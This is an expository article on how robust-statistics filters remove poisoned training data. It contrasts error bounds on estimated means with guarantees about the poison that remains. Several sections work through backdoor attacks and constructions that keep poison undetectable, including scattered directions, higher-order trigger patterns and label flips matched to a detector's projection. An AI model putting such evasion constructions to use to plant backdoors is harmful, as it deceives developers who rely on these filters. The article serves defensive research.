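# From robust estimation error bounds to guarantees on removing poisoned training points

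## Contaminated training data, robust estimates and what a filter could promise

Robust statistics studies estimation when part of the data is wrong. The errors may be innocent, such as a curator's slip, or deliberate. Deliberate errors are now a practical worry in machine learning, because developers train models on examples from websites, customers and paid crowdworkers and cannot vet them all. Planting examples in such a collection to change the trained model is called *data poisoning*. Some defences use methods from robust statistics to try to find the planted examples and delete them before the final training run. Most theorems about these methods concern how accurately one can estimate an average, whereas a developer who has just deleted a few hundred suspicious images wants to know whether any planted ones remain.

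A *poisoned example* is a training example that the adversary supplied, and a *clean example* is one from the distribution the developer meant to sample. The *contamination fraction*, ε (epsilon), is the share of the data set that the adversary has added or replaced.

### Two models of contamination

A guarantee against an adversary must specify what the adversary can do. The statistician Peter Huber introduced the oldest commonly used model in 1964. Each data point comes from the clean distribution D with probability 1 − ε and from another distribution E with probability ε, so the developer samples from the mixture (1 − ε)D + εE. The adversary can choose any E, but must do so before the developer draws the sample, and can only add points.

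In the *strong contamination* model, n clean points are drawn first. The adversary then inspects them all and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. Unlike Huber's adversary, this one sees the actual sample and can remove clean points as well as add bad ones, as Kamath (2024) notes in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*. Removal matters because an adversary can skew a data set by deleting points from one side of it. An estimator that withstands strong contamination also withstands Huber's kind, and an impossibility result proved for Huber's weaker adversary also holds for the stronger one.

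Attacks on neural networks usually fall between these models. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) assumes an adversary who has the training data, knows the network's architecture and training algorithm, and injects examples, but does not train the network. Like Huber's adversary, this one only adds points, but it can see the clean data when choosing them.

Papers also define ε differently, which can mislead readers. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) divides the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean examples in the class under attack. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. If an adversary adds 250 images to one class, the contamination is 5% by that definition, 4.8% of the enlarged class, and only about 0.5% of the whole training set. The filters examine one class at a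 time, so ε normally refers to a single class.

### Why the ordinary mean fails

We represent each example as a vector of d numbers. The *mean* is the average of these vectors. A direction is a vector v of length one. Projecting each point x onto v gives a number, v·x, and the variance of these numbers is the *variance along v*. The *covariance matrix* Σ determines the variance along every direction, because the variance along v equals vᵀΣv. Its top eigenvector is the direction in which the data spreads most. When the covariance is the identity matrix, the variance is one in every direction.

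A single bad point can move the sample mean arbitrarily far. Replacing one of 1,000 numbers close to zero with a million raises the mean to about 1,000 but barely changes the median. For one-dimensional Gaussian data with variance one, Kamath gives the median's error as of order 1/√n + ε. The 1/√n term is ordinary sampling error, and Kamath calls the ε term the "cost of contamination".

In high dimensions, poisoned points can shift the mean substantially even when no single point looks unusually remote. A typical draw from a d-dimensional Gaussian with identity covariance lies about √d from the mean, so an adversary can put every poisoned point at that distance, all in the same direction. Together they move the mean by about ε√d, which is one standard deviation when d = 10,000 and ε = 1%. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains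 that taking the median of each coordinate separately does not solve the problem, since small errors in every coordinate can again add up to order ε√d.

Other estimators avoid the dependence on dimension, but until 2016 the known ones took time exponential in d. The first algorithms to avoid this exponential running time look for directions in which the data has suspiciously large variance. A *filter* is an algorithm of this kind that gives each point an *outlier score* and deletes or down-weights the points with high scores.

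### The smallest possible error

A *robust estimator* is one whose answer stays near the truth despite contamination. How accurately any such estimator can locate the clean mean depends on how much one assumes about the clean data. *Sub-Gaussian* data has tails that fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. Bounded covariance is a far weaker condition. It requires only that the variance along each direction be at most σ², so the tails may be heavy. The rates below measure the straight-line distance between the estimate and the true mean, omitting constant factors.

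| Assumption about the clean data | Best possible error | At ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, identity covariance | ε | 0.01 |
| Sub-Gaussian, identity covariance | ε√(log(1/ε)) | about 0.02 |
| Covariance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | 0.1σ |

None of these contains the dimension d or the sample size n. A finite sample adds an error, usually of order √(d/n), that shrinks as n grows, but the contamination term remains.

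The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* explains why, for an adversary who may both add and remove probability mass. Let X and Y be two candidate clean distributions that differ in at most a 2ε share of their probability, and let Z be an equal mixture of the two. Z differs from each by at most ε, so the adversary can produce Z from either one. The developer sees samples from Z in both cases, and more samples cannot reveal which distribution was the clean one. If the means of X and Y are δ apart, every estimator must therefore be off by at least δ/2 in at least one of the two cases.

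For Gaussians with identity covariance, δ can be of order ε. Heavy tails make it larger. If the variance is bounded by σ², an ε fraction of the clean points can lie about σ/√ε from the mean, since they contribute only ε × σ²/ε = σ² to the variance. These points contribute ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε to the mean, and an adversary can remove them, or add fake ones to data that had none.

The same argument also applies to deletion. Z is consistent with two histories, and a given point may be poisoned in one and clean in the other. When that happens, no one can tell from the data alone whether the point is poisoned.

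The floor is a real limit, not an artefact of loose analysis. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) describes the known rates for mean estimation as tight or nearly tight for many families of distributions, under all the standard contamination models. In linear regression under Huber's model, the best error also includes a term proportional to ε, and *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) likewise concludes that a constant ε rules out an estimate that converges to the truth.

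For Gaussian data under strong contamination, the computationally efficient algorithms reach an error of ε√(log(1/ε)) rather than ε. Diakonikolas and Kane cite a proof that algorithms restricted to statistical queries, a broad class, need more than polynomial time to do any better.

### Backdoors and the filter-and-retrain defence

Poisoning can aim to lower a model's overall accuracy, which a developer may notice in routine tests. A *backdoor* is harder to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines backdoor poisoning as an attack that makes a model misclassify inputs containing a particular pattern, the *trigger*. The model behaves normally on other inputs.

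The best-known example of a backdoor attack uses a stop sign. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a traffic-sign detector that reads stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small yellow square is stuck to them. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign. In their scenario, the attacker also trains the network. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, recast the attack as pure data poisoning. The attacker adds the sticker to pictures of stop signs, labels them "speed limit" and puts them in the training set, and the developer unknowingly trains on them. The usual measure of harm is the *attack success rate*, the share of test inputs containing the trigger (here, the sticker) that the model assigns to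 the attacker's target class.

Some attacks leave labels alone and alter only the images, but the stop-sign version is the one to keep in mind for the standard defence. As Tran and colleagues set it out, the developer does the following:

1. Train a network on the whole data set, poison included.
2. Take one class at a time, run its examples through the network and record each example's *representation*, the vector that the network computes at an inner layer.
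3. Subtract the class's mean representation, find the direction of largest variance, and use each example's squared projection on that direction as its outlier score.
4. Delete the highest scorers in the class, to the number of 1.5 times an assumed upper limit on the poisoned examples.
5. Train a new network, from a fresh random start, on what is left.

The method begins by training a model that we expect to be compromised, because training can make the sticker easier to detect. The sticker alone is an excellent predictor of the "speed limit" label, so training tends to amplify its signal in the network's inner layers. In the raw pixels, the ordinary variation among photographs drowns out that signal.

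Variants change the middle of the procedure. Chen and colleagues split the representations of each class into two clusters and judge whether one of them is poison. Hayase and colleagues first work out which class the adversary has targeted. They then robustly estimate the mean and covariance of that class's clean representations and *whiten* the data, rescaling it so that clean examples have equal variance in every direction, before they compute scores. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) still follows the general recipe, applying scoring and deletion to the training data of models that match images with captions.

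### Three promises

Someone who offers a developer such a filter could promise three different things.

*Remaining poison* is the number of poisoned examples left after filtering, or their share of the filtered data. *Clean loss* is the number of clean examples the filter removed. The *behaviour of the retrained model* covers its accuracy on ordinary inputs and the attack's success rate on triggered ones.

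Suppose a class holds 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned images, and the filter deletes 375 images (1.5 times 250), of which 200 are poisoned. That leaves 50 poisoned images, about 1% of the 4,875 that remain, and removes 175 clean images, or 3.5% of the clean ones. Whether the backdoor survives retraining depends on whether 50 images are enough for this network to learn this trigger, which can't be determined from either percentage.

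A filter can do well on one measure and badly on another. Deleting nothing avoids any clean loss but leaves all the poison, while deleting the whole class removes the poison along with every clean image in that class. A filter that deletes only clean images leaves the developer worse off than before, because the number of poisoned images stays the same and their share of the data rises. In this example, deleting 375 images when only 250 are poisoned removes at least 125 clean ones, even with perfect scores. If the developer does not know the target class and deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes, the clean loss is at least 3,500 images, or 7% of the clean training set.

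Claims about the model's behaviour need a separate argument about learning. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) treats filtering backdoored examples and training a backdoor-resistant classifier as two separate problems, then proves them nearly equivalent statistically. The equivalence depends on a special training objective that penalises errors on triggered inputs, which plain retraining, the last step of the usual defence, does not use.

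An error bound from robust statistics limits the distance between the estimated mean and the clean mean to some function of ε. The bound involves only these two vectors, not a set of deleted examples or a trained model, so it doesn't address any of the three promises.

The median, for example, satisfies the best possible error bound for one-dimensional Gaussian data but deletes nothing, so every poisoned example remains. The truncated mean, another robust estimator, drops a fixed share of the points at both ends regardless of who supplied them, so it would discard clean data even without an adversary. Diakonikolas and Kane state that an estimator need not find every outlier, only the "consequential" ones, which can shift the estimate appreciably. The theorem that Hayase and colleagues rely on likewise bounds the error of the estimated mean and covariance, given Gaussian clean data and a large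 enough sample, but does not quantify how much poison the later scoring step will catch.

An accurate mean does constrain the remaining poison a little. Suppose the filter's estimate is the mean of the points it kept, and a theorem places that estimate within 0.1 of the true mean. If poison makes up a share r of the kept points and its mean lies a distance s from the clean mean, it shifts the estimate by about r × s. Ignoring any shift from the loss of clean points, the theorem limits this product, so r can be larger when s is smaller. The bound allows 1% poison at distance 10 or 5% at distance 2.

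## Proofs that filtering gives an accurate mean or covariance

Poisoned points can move the mean far only if many of them lie off in a common direction, which also increases the variance in that direction. Filters with proven guarantees therefore delete points until no direction has suspiciously large variance, then return the mean of the remaining points. The proof has two parts, neither of which requires the filter to identify the poisoned points. The first shows that data with small variance in every direction has an accurate mean, provided it still contains most of the clean points. The second shows that the filter keeps most of the clean points.

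### The filter as a loop

For clean data with variance about one in every direction, Diakonikolas and Kane write the filter as a loop:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the current points.
2. Find the direction v of largest variance.
3. If the variance along v is at most 1 + λ, where λ is a preset allowance, stop and return the current mean.
4. Otherwise give each point an outlier score, delete it with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, and return to step 1.

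The simplest score is the squared projection (v·(x − m))², where m is the current mean. Every round deletes at least the highest-scoring point, so the loop must end. An easy way to carry out step 4 is to draw one random threshold between zero and the highest score and delete every point whose score reaches it.

Some clean points also have large projections, so no cut-off can be relied on to delete only poison. The filter therefore deletes points at random, each with probability proportional to its score. The expected number of deletions in any group is then proportional to that group's total score, so the proof can compare the total scores of the clean and poisoned points without tracking individual points.

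In an example with 5,000 points, 4,750 are clean, with mean zero and variance one in every direction. The other 250 are poisoned and all lie at one spot, ten standard deviations from the clean mean. In that direction, they shift the overall mean to 0.5 and raise the variance to 5.7. Each poisoned point scores 9.5², or about 90, while a clean point scores 1.25 on average. If the clean data is Gaussian, the poisoned points have the highest score, so a single round deletes all 250 of them and, on average, about 66 clean points. The variance is then back to about one, and the filter stops.

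The backdoor filter of Tran and colleagues uses the same score but runs only once, without a stopping test or random deletion, so the theorems below don't cover it as it stands.

### Stability

The proofs use very little about the distribution of the clean data. They need the clean sample to be *stable*, which roughly means that deleting any small part of it hardly changes its mean or covariance. Let S be a set of clean points and μ the true mean. S is (ε, δ)-stable if the following two conditions hold for every direction v and every subset S′ that contains at least a 1 − ε share of S:

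- **Mean condition:** the average of v·(x − μ) over S′ lies between −δ and δ.
- **Variance condition:** the average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ lies within δ²/ε of 1.

If an ε share of the points lies δ/ε from the mean in one direction, those points contribute ε × δ/ε = δ to the mean and ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance, which equal the two tolerances.

In a very large Gaussian sample with ε = 5%, deleting the top 5% of points along some direction shifts the mean by 0.11. Deleting the 5% that lie furthest out on either side cuts the variance from 1 to 0.76. Both changes correspond to δ ≈ 0.11, since the drop in variance is about δ²/ε = 0.11²/0.05 ≈ 0.24.

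For sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance, Diakonikolas and Kane show that a sample of order d/ε² points is stable with high probability, with δ of order ε√(log(1/ε)). If the covariance is only bounded by the identity, d/ε points suffice, up to logarithmic factors, and δ is of order √ε. These values of δ match the best possible errors for the two kinds of data, so a filter with error of order δ is optimal up to a constant factor.

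The required sample sizes are large for image classification. For vectors of 512 numbers and ε = 5%, d/ε² is about 205,000 before any constant factor, or about 40 times the size of a CIFAR-10 class. A smaller sample can still be stable, but with a larger δ, which weakens the guarantee.

### Why a small variance certifies the mean

When the filter stops, the variance of the remaining points is at most 1 + λ in every direction. If a 1 − ε fraction of these points is clean and they include nearly all of a stable clean set, the certificate lemma implies that their mean is within a constant multiple of δ + √(ελ) of the true mean.

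To see why, split the current points into clean and poisoned, and let Δ be the vector from the clean mean to the poisoned mean. The covariance of the whole set is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

Now measure the variance along Δ:

- The clean points have variance at least 1 − δ²/ε, by stability.
- The poisoned points' own variance cannot be negative.
- The gap between the two means adds ε(1 − ε)|Δ|².

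The total is at most 1 + λ, and rearranging limits the gap |Δ| to order δ/ε + √(λ/ε). The poison shifts the overall mean by ε|Δ|, which is of order δ + √(ελ), and the missing clean points shift it by at most another δ. If the allowance λ is of order δ²/ε, the whole error is of order δ.

The lemma applies to any set of points that meets its conditions, however the set was produced. The proof does not use the number of poisoned points deleted. It also does not use the poison's own variance, so the lemma does not rule out poison scattered evenly around the clean mean, for which Δ is zero.

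Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, state a version of the lemma for filters that reduce the weight of suspicious points instead of deleting them. It requires bounded variance in every direction and a filter that has removed at least as much weight from the poisoned points as from the clean ones. A filter that has done nothing meets the second condition, because it has removed zero weight from both groups. So if the contaminated data already has acceptable variance, the lemma guarantees that the mean of the untouched data set is accurate, even though the data set still contains every poisoned example.

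### Counting the deletions

Small variance does not guarantee an accurate mean if the filter has deleted the clean data. A filter that deleted all but one point, for example, would leave a variance of zero and a useless mean. The second argument rules this out by showing that each round deletes, in expectation, at least as many poisoned points as clean ones. Expected deletions are proportional to total scores, so it is enough to show that the poisoned points have at least half of the total score.

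Plain squared projections don't always have this property. If the 250 poisoned points are at distance 4 instead of 10, the variance along their direction is 1.71, which is high enough to look suspicious. But the 4,750 clean points have a combined score of 4,940, compared with 3,610 for the poisoned points, because there are 19 times as many clean points, even though each scores little. A round of deletion would therefore remove more clean points than poisoned ones on average.

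Diakonikolas and Kane avoid this by keeping the scores of only the ε share of points with the largest squared projections and setting all other scores to zero. Stability limits how much any small group of clean points can contribute, so clean points add at most about 2δ²/ε, plus smaller terms, to the average truncated score over the data set. When the variance exceeds 1 + 8δ²/ε, the poison adds at least (16/3)δ²/ε, so clean points contribute less than half of the total. In the example with poison at distance 4 and Gaussian clean data, only about one clean point lies far enough out to rank among the top 250.

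Rohatgi and Syrgkanis (2021), in *Robust Generalized Method of Moments*, keep the plain squared projections and make the stopping rule far more lenient. Their filter, part of a method for econometric estimation, stops once the largest variance is at most 24 times an upper bound on the clean variance. Above that level, they show, the poison must hold at least half of the score. There are two cases:

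- If the overall mean is close to the clean mean, the clean points' average score is at most 12 times the variance bound, no more than half of the average over all points.
- If the overall mean is far from the clean mean, the poison must be much further away on the other side, because the overall mean is the balance point between the groups. With 19 clean points for each poisoned one, the poisoned mean is 19 times as far from the balance point as the clean mean is. Squaring the distances more than makes up for the smaller number of points.

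For either way of scoring, let D be the number of clean points missing plus the number of poisoned points remaining. Deleting a clean point raises D by one and deleting a poisoned point lowers it by one, so the expected value of D never rises from one round to the next. Such a sequence is called a *supermartingale*. If it is also never negative, then by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches C times its starting value is at most 1/C.

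Diakonikolas and Kane assume strong contamination, so D starts at 2εn because εn clean points are already missing and εn poisoned points are present. With C = 3, they conclude that with probability at least 2/3, D never exceeds 6εn. In that case, at least a 1 − 6ε fraction of the original clean set survives to the end, and the certificate lemma gives an accurate mean if the clean set is stable against deleting a 6ε fraction of its points. An informal remark just before their theorem gives the loss as 2ε, but the proof supports 6ε. For n = 5,000 and ε = 5%, at least 3,500 of the original 5,000 clean points survive with probability at least 2/3.

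The failure probability of one in three comes from the crude inequality. If the filter deletes each point independently, a closer analysis shows that the failure probability is exponentially small in the number of poisoned points. Reducing the points' weights instead of deleting them removes the randomness, but it may take as many rounds as there are poisoned points.

Another filter, for Gaussian data, uses a fixed cut-off. It looks for a distance beyond which the data has several times as many points as a Gaussian tail allows, and deletes everything further out. If the clean sample also satisfies a condition on its tails, fewer than a third of the points deleted in each round are clean. Over the whole run, the filter therefore deletes fewer than half as many clean points as poisoned ones, or fewer than 125 clean points when there are 250 poisoned ones.

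### The same count says nothing useful about remaining poison

D includes the poisoned points that remain after filtering, so the bound D ≤ 6εn implies that at most 6εn of them remain. The adversary supplied only εn poisoned points, so this bound doesn't show that filtering removed any. For example, if 250 of 5,000 points are poisoned, the theorem guarantees only that at most 1,500 poisoned points remain.

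Better constants would not let this argument show that the filter removes any poison. Suppose the adversary only adds points, so that D starts at εn. Ville's inequality with C = 3 then keeps D below 3εn, which is a better bound on the clean loss but still three times the initial number of poisoned points. Showing that any poison was removed would require C below 1, where the inequality is trivial. The argument shows only that D is unlikely to grow much, and D can stay at its starting value if the filter stops in its first round.

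Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, prove a stronger statement about the scores. Their adversary replaces an ε share of the points and can also shift all the clean points slightly. They show that the clean points' truncated scores add up to at most a tenth of the total score, provided the filter acts only when the variance exceeds its clean value by a sufficiently large multiple of δ²/ε. Each round then deletes, in expectation, at least nine poisoned points for every clean one.

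This gives a much better bound on the number of clean points deleted. The number of clean points deleted plus one ninth of the remaining poison now does not grow in expectation. With 250 poisoned points, that sum starts at about 28. While the lemma's conditions hold, the filter therefore deletes at most 28 clean points on average, and with probability 2/3 it deletes no more than 83. The sum again gives a limit above 250 for the remaining poison. Pittas and Pensia use the lemma for the usual purpose, to keep D within 20εn with probability at least 9/10.

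The favourable ratio depends on filtering only when the variance is well above normal, but a filter that tolerates more variance can leave more poison in the data.

### Estimating the covariance

To estimate a mean, the filter compares the largest variance in any direction with the value it should have in clean data. When the covariance is unknown, the filter has no such value to compare against, and clean data may also have a large variance in some direction.

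A simple filter is enough if the aim is only to find a direction in which the clean data varies a lot. *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) describes a basic method that projects the data onto its direction of largest variance and robustly estimates the clean variance there, which is a one-dimensional problem. If the estimate agrees with the observed variance, the filter stops. Otherwise, a small number of poisoned points must account for the difference, and the filter tries to remove them.

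Estimating the variance accurately in every direction at once is harder. For Gaussian data and a small constant ε, about d samples contain enough information, up to logarithmic factors. But Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a proof that algorithms restricted to statistical queries need about d² samples to compute the estimate efficiently. For 512-dimensional vectors, d² is about 262,000.

Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi (2025), in *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator*, avoid the d² requirement when the contamination is low. Their algorithm needs only about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, for sub-Gaussian data with mean zero. It divides the data into two halves and repeats these steps:

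1. Delete any point that is too long when measured against the covariance of either half. Under the theorem's conditions, this step deletes no clean points.
2. Flag pairs of points in the same half whose inner product is too large, measured against the covariance of the other half. Poisoned points that stretch a common direction tend to have large inner products with one another, whereas clean points in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular.
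3. Find the direction in which the flagged points account for the largest share of the variance. If that share is small, stop and return the covariance of the remaining points.
4. Otherwise score the flagged points by their squared projections on that direction, delete points with a random threshold, and repeat.

Duchi and colleagues prove that, as long as the filter has not deleted too many clean points, each round either stops with an accurate covariance or deletes more poisoned points than clean ones in expectation. They then use the same counting argument to show that the number of clean points deleted plus the number of poisoned points remaining, which starts at no more than εn, never exceeds Cεn with probability at least 1 − 1/C. This limits how many clean points are deleted, but since C must be greater than 1, the limit on remaining poisoned points is again larger than the number supplied.

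The result holds only when ε is well below 1/√d. They write that their estimator "fails catastrophically" above that level. With 400 dimensions, 1/√d is 5%, so a class with 5% poison would be outside the safe range. This limit matters for defences that whiten representations before scoring them, as Hayase and colleagues do, because whitening depends on an accurate covariance.

### What the certificate says about the poison that stays

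The stopping test limits how far out the remaining poison can be and how much of it can be that far out. The counting argument gives no useful information about the remaining poison.

When the filter stops, the variance of the kept points is at most some value V in every direction. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so if a share q of the kept points lies more than t from the kept mean along some direction, those points contribute at least qt² to the variance. Therefore q ≤ V/t², which is Chebyshev's inequality. The same bound holds for the poisoned points among them. If the clean variance is at most σ² and the filter stops at a constant multiple of σ², then the share of kept points that are poisoned and lie more than t from the mean in any given direction is at most of order σ²/t².

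If V = 1.5, for example, at most 6% of the kept points can lie more than 5 units from the mean along a given direction, and at most 1.5% can lie more than 10 units away. This is an *influence* bound, since it restricts poison according to how strongly it can affect the mean and variance. It does not restrict poison close to the mean, because the permitted share exceeds 100% when t² is smaller than V.

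The decomposition behind the certificate lemma gives a sharper limit, because the clean points use up most of the permitted variance. Let r be the share of poison among the kept points, s the distance between the poisoned and clean means, and suppose the clean variance is one. Then

r(1 − r)s² ≤ V − (1 − r).

Pittas and Pensia derive a bound of this kind for the outliers still present, covering both their spread and the distance between the two means. For sub-Gaussian data and the usual stopping rule, the mean of an ε share of poison can be at most a constant times √(log(1/ε)) from the clean mean. This distance is roughly where the tail of the clean data begins, and at ε = 5% it is about 1.7 before the constant.

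The table again uses the 5,000 points, with all the poison at one spot and a filter that stops when the largest variance is at most 1.5. It gives the greatest distance, in standard deviations of the clean data, at which the poison does not trigger the filter.

| Poisoned points among 5,000 | Greatest distance from the clean mean | Shift in the overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 22 | 0.02 |
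| 50 | 7.2 | 0.07 |
| 250 | 3.4 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 2.6 | 0.26 |

With 250 poisoned points at distance 3.4, the variance in their direction is 0.95 + 0.0475 × 3.4², or just under 1.5, so the filter stops in its first round without deleting anything. Its estimate is off by only 0.17, which satisfies the theorem's guarantee, but all 250 poisoned examples are still used in training.

These points are easy to detect. In Gaussian data, fewer than two of the 4,750 clean points would lie beyond 3.4 in that direction, so a histogram of the projections would show a clear spike. This problem is therefore different from that of poison that is indistinguishable from clean data. One more round with truncated scores would, on average, delete roughly 70% of the poison and only a few clean points, but the stopping test ends the filtering before that round because the mean is already accurate enough.

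A stricter threshold would catch more. If the filter stopped only at a variance of 1.1, the 250 points would have to move in to about 1.8 standard deviations. But sampling noise limits how strict the threshold can be. The largest variance in a clean Gaussian sample is about (1 + √(d/n))², by a standard result on random matrices. For 4,750 clean points, that is 1.3 in 100 dimensions and nearly 1.8 in 512. In 512 dimensions, even a threshold of 1.5 would make the filter delete points from clean data.

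The thresholds in the proofs are often much looser. Under Rohatgi and Syrgkanis's rule, the filter stops once the variance falls to 24, so 250 poisoned points could sit 22 standard deviations away and shift the mean by 1.1 standard deviations. Their explicit error bound for this case is 6.6 standard deviations. The bound shrinks with √ε as it should, but at 5% contamination its constants are too large for it to be much use to a developer.

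The influence bound also applies to one direction at a time. An adversary with 250 points can divide them into 50 groups of five and place each group along a different perpendicular axis. Each group can then use the full variance allowance of its axis, so all 250 points can lie about 23 standard deviations from the clean mean without pushing the variance in any direction above 1.5. The mean shifts by 0.17, as before. Checking each point's distance from the clean mean would expose this arrangement only in low dimensions, where typical clean points lie much closer to the mean than the poisoned points do.

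Dong and colleagues designed their scores for such mixed outliers. An ordinary filter looks at one direction per round and may need as many as d rounds if the adversary uses d perpendicular directions. Their method scores points against many high-variance directions at once, which makes the filter much faster. It still stops once the largest variance is below a constant, so, like the ordinary filter, it can leave in poison that stays within the allowance on every axis.

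## Examples in which the estimate is accurate and the poison stays

The 250 points at distance 3.4 stayed in the data only because the filter stopped early, and they would have been visible in a histogram. Other poison can survive a much more thorough search, either because it follows the same distribution as the clean data or because it differs in ways that the mean and covariance don't capture. In both cases the estimated mean can be very accurate.

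### One data set with two explanations

The argument for the smallest possible error used two clean distributions that an adversary can turn into the same mixture by adding and removing points. Diakonikolas and Kane show that Huber's adversary, who only adds points, can do the same.

Suppose the data is one-dimensional and 5% of the points are poisoned. The clean distribution is a Gaussian with variance one, and its mean is either −0.066 (Gaussian A) or +0.066 (Gaussian B). A is denser to the left of zero and B is denser to the right. The adversary adds poison wherever the clean distribution is less dense than the other Gaussian, until the density of the combined data is proportional to the higher of the two curves at each point. The developer therefore sees the same data whether the clean distribution is A and all the poison lies to the right of zero, or it is B and all the poison lies to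 the left.

This works only if 5% is enough poison to fill the gap between the curves. The *total variation distance* between two distributions measures that gap as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same region. According to *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015), a share ε of poison can make any two clean distributions indistinguishable if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 5% this limit is 0.053, which is the distance between A and B.

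A developer who estimates the mean as zero is off by 0.066 in either case, and no estimator can guarantee a smaller error. But no procedure can identify which points are poisoned, because any point that is poisoned under one explanation is clean under the other.

Even a developer who learned that A was the clean distribution could not tell which points were poisoned. Only one in ten of the points to the right of zero is poisoned, and even at three standard deviations out the share is only one in three. A developer who doesn't know which distribution is clean can do no better than delete points from both ends. To catch half of the poison under either explanation, the developer must delete about a quarter of the data. In a class of 5,000 images, that is about 1,270 images, of which 125 are poisoned.

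*A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) also notes that no one can estimate ε, the fraction of poisoned examples, when the poison may have any distribution. The adversary might draw the poison from the clean distribution itself, and then a data set with 5% poison looks the same as one with none. It is therefore impossible to confirm from the data the upper limit on poisoned examples that Tran and colleagues assume for their filter.

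The same work contains a test for which of two candidate distributions is the clean one. The test takes the region where the first candidate is denser, computes the share of the data that falls there, and picks the candidate whose predicted share is closer. If the total variation distance between the candidates exceeds 2ε, the probability of a wrong choice falls exponentially with the number of points. With 5,000 points, 5% poison and two Gaussians half a standard deviation apart, the bound on that probability is below one in a billion. The developer then knows almost for certain which distribution is clean, but not which points are poisoned.

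### Poison in random directions

In high dimensions, an adversary can hide poisoned points by scattering them in different directions. In 512 dimensions, 250 poisoned points among 5,000 shift the mean by 1.13 if they all lie in the same direction at the typical distance from the mean, √512 ≈ 22.6. If each lies in its own random direction, their contributions mostly cancel and the shift is only about 0.07, which adds little to the clean mean's ordinary sampling error of about 0.33.

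The covariance doesn't reveal the poison either. Poisoned points spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d have variance one in every direction, as the clean data does. Each is at a typical distance from the mean and nearly perpendicular to the others, so checks on single points or pairs, such as those of Duchi and colleagues, don't detect them.

Poisoned points that all lie at distance exactly √d are still detectable, because the distances of clean Gaussian points vary by about 0.7 around that value. The adversary can prevent this by drawing the distances from the clean distribution too. Each poisoned point, with its random direction, is then a draw from the clean Gaussian, so no test on the vectors can do better than guessing.

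Dong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the poison differs enough from the clean data for an exhaustive search, given unlimited computing power, to find most of it. Otherwise, they write, outlier detection "is not a meaningful problem", and estimating the mean is easy because the ordinary average is already accurate. So the poison's similarity to the clean data both keeps the average accurate and makes the poison undetectable.

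### Poison that differs only in its label or trigger

Training examples have labels as well as feature vectors, so poison can do harm through its labels even when its vectors have the same distribution as the clean ones. For example, an adversary can copy clean photographs and change only the labels. A filter that uses only the photographs cannot distinguish the copies from the originals, and the mean and covariance of the images are unaffected.

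Backdoor filters work on one class at a time, which gives them some information about the labels. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" may look out of place among real speed-limit signs. An adversary can avoid this mismatch by adding a trigger to genuine pictures of the target class and leaving their labels unchanged.

Even a trigger that is very rare in clean data can leave the mean and covariance unchanged. Suppose each example has 15 features, each +1 or −1, that behave like independent coin flips in clean data. For each poisoned example, the adversary sets four features by coin flips and the other eleven to the products of two, three or all four of those values. Every feature averages zero and every pair of features is uncorrelated, so the poison has exactly the clean mean and covariance. But it uses only 16 of the 32,768 possible combinations. About two of 4,750 clean examples would have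 one of those combinations by chance, compared with all 250 poisoned examples.

Someone who knows the pattern can easily separate this poison from clean data. The mean and covariance do not reveal it because they describe features only singly and in pairs, and the pattern involves three or more. A neural network that learned the pattern might give the poisoned examples distinctive representations, which is the hope behind scoring representations instead of raw inputs. This depends on the training and the attack, and the theorems on robust estimation do not cover it.

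*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) describes a small attack against a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly. The data are two Gaussian clouds labelled +1 and −1. The detector multiplies each point by its label, projects the result on a fixed direction and checks whether the projections follow the expected Gaussian distribution. The adversary, who knows the direction, flips a point's label and shifts the point so that its projection lands equally far on the other side of the mean. Since the Gaussian is symmetric, the distribution of projections stays the same.

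In one example, the adversary replaces about half of 150 points. The detector's test gives a p-value of 0.24, so the detector raises no alarm, even though the trained classifier's decision boundary has moved. Half is far more than a realistic attacker would control, but the distribution of the projections stays the same whatever share of the points is replaced. The attack depends on knowing the direction the detector projects onto, and a detector that used a different direction might catch it.

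### A limit on every test

Between poison that is identical to clean data and poison that is obvious, the total variation distance sets a limit on how well any test can sort the two. Let P be the distribution of clean examples and Q that of poisoned ones, and let the test flag every example in some region A. Then:

- the false-alarm share, meaning the share of clean examples that the test flags, is P(A);
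- the missed share, meaning the share of poisoned examples that it fails to flag, is 1 − Q(A).

Their sum is 1 − (Q(A) − P(A)). By definition, Q(A) − P(A) can never exceed the total variation distance between P and Q, so

missed share + false-alarm share ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

The best test reaches this limit by flagging every example that is more likely under Q than under P. Randomizing the test doesn't help, because a randomized test is an average of tests that obey the same limit.

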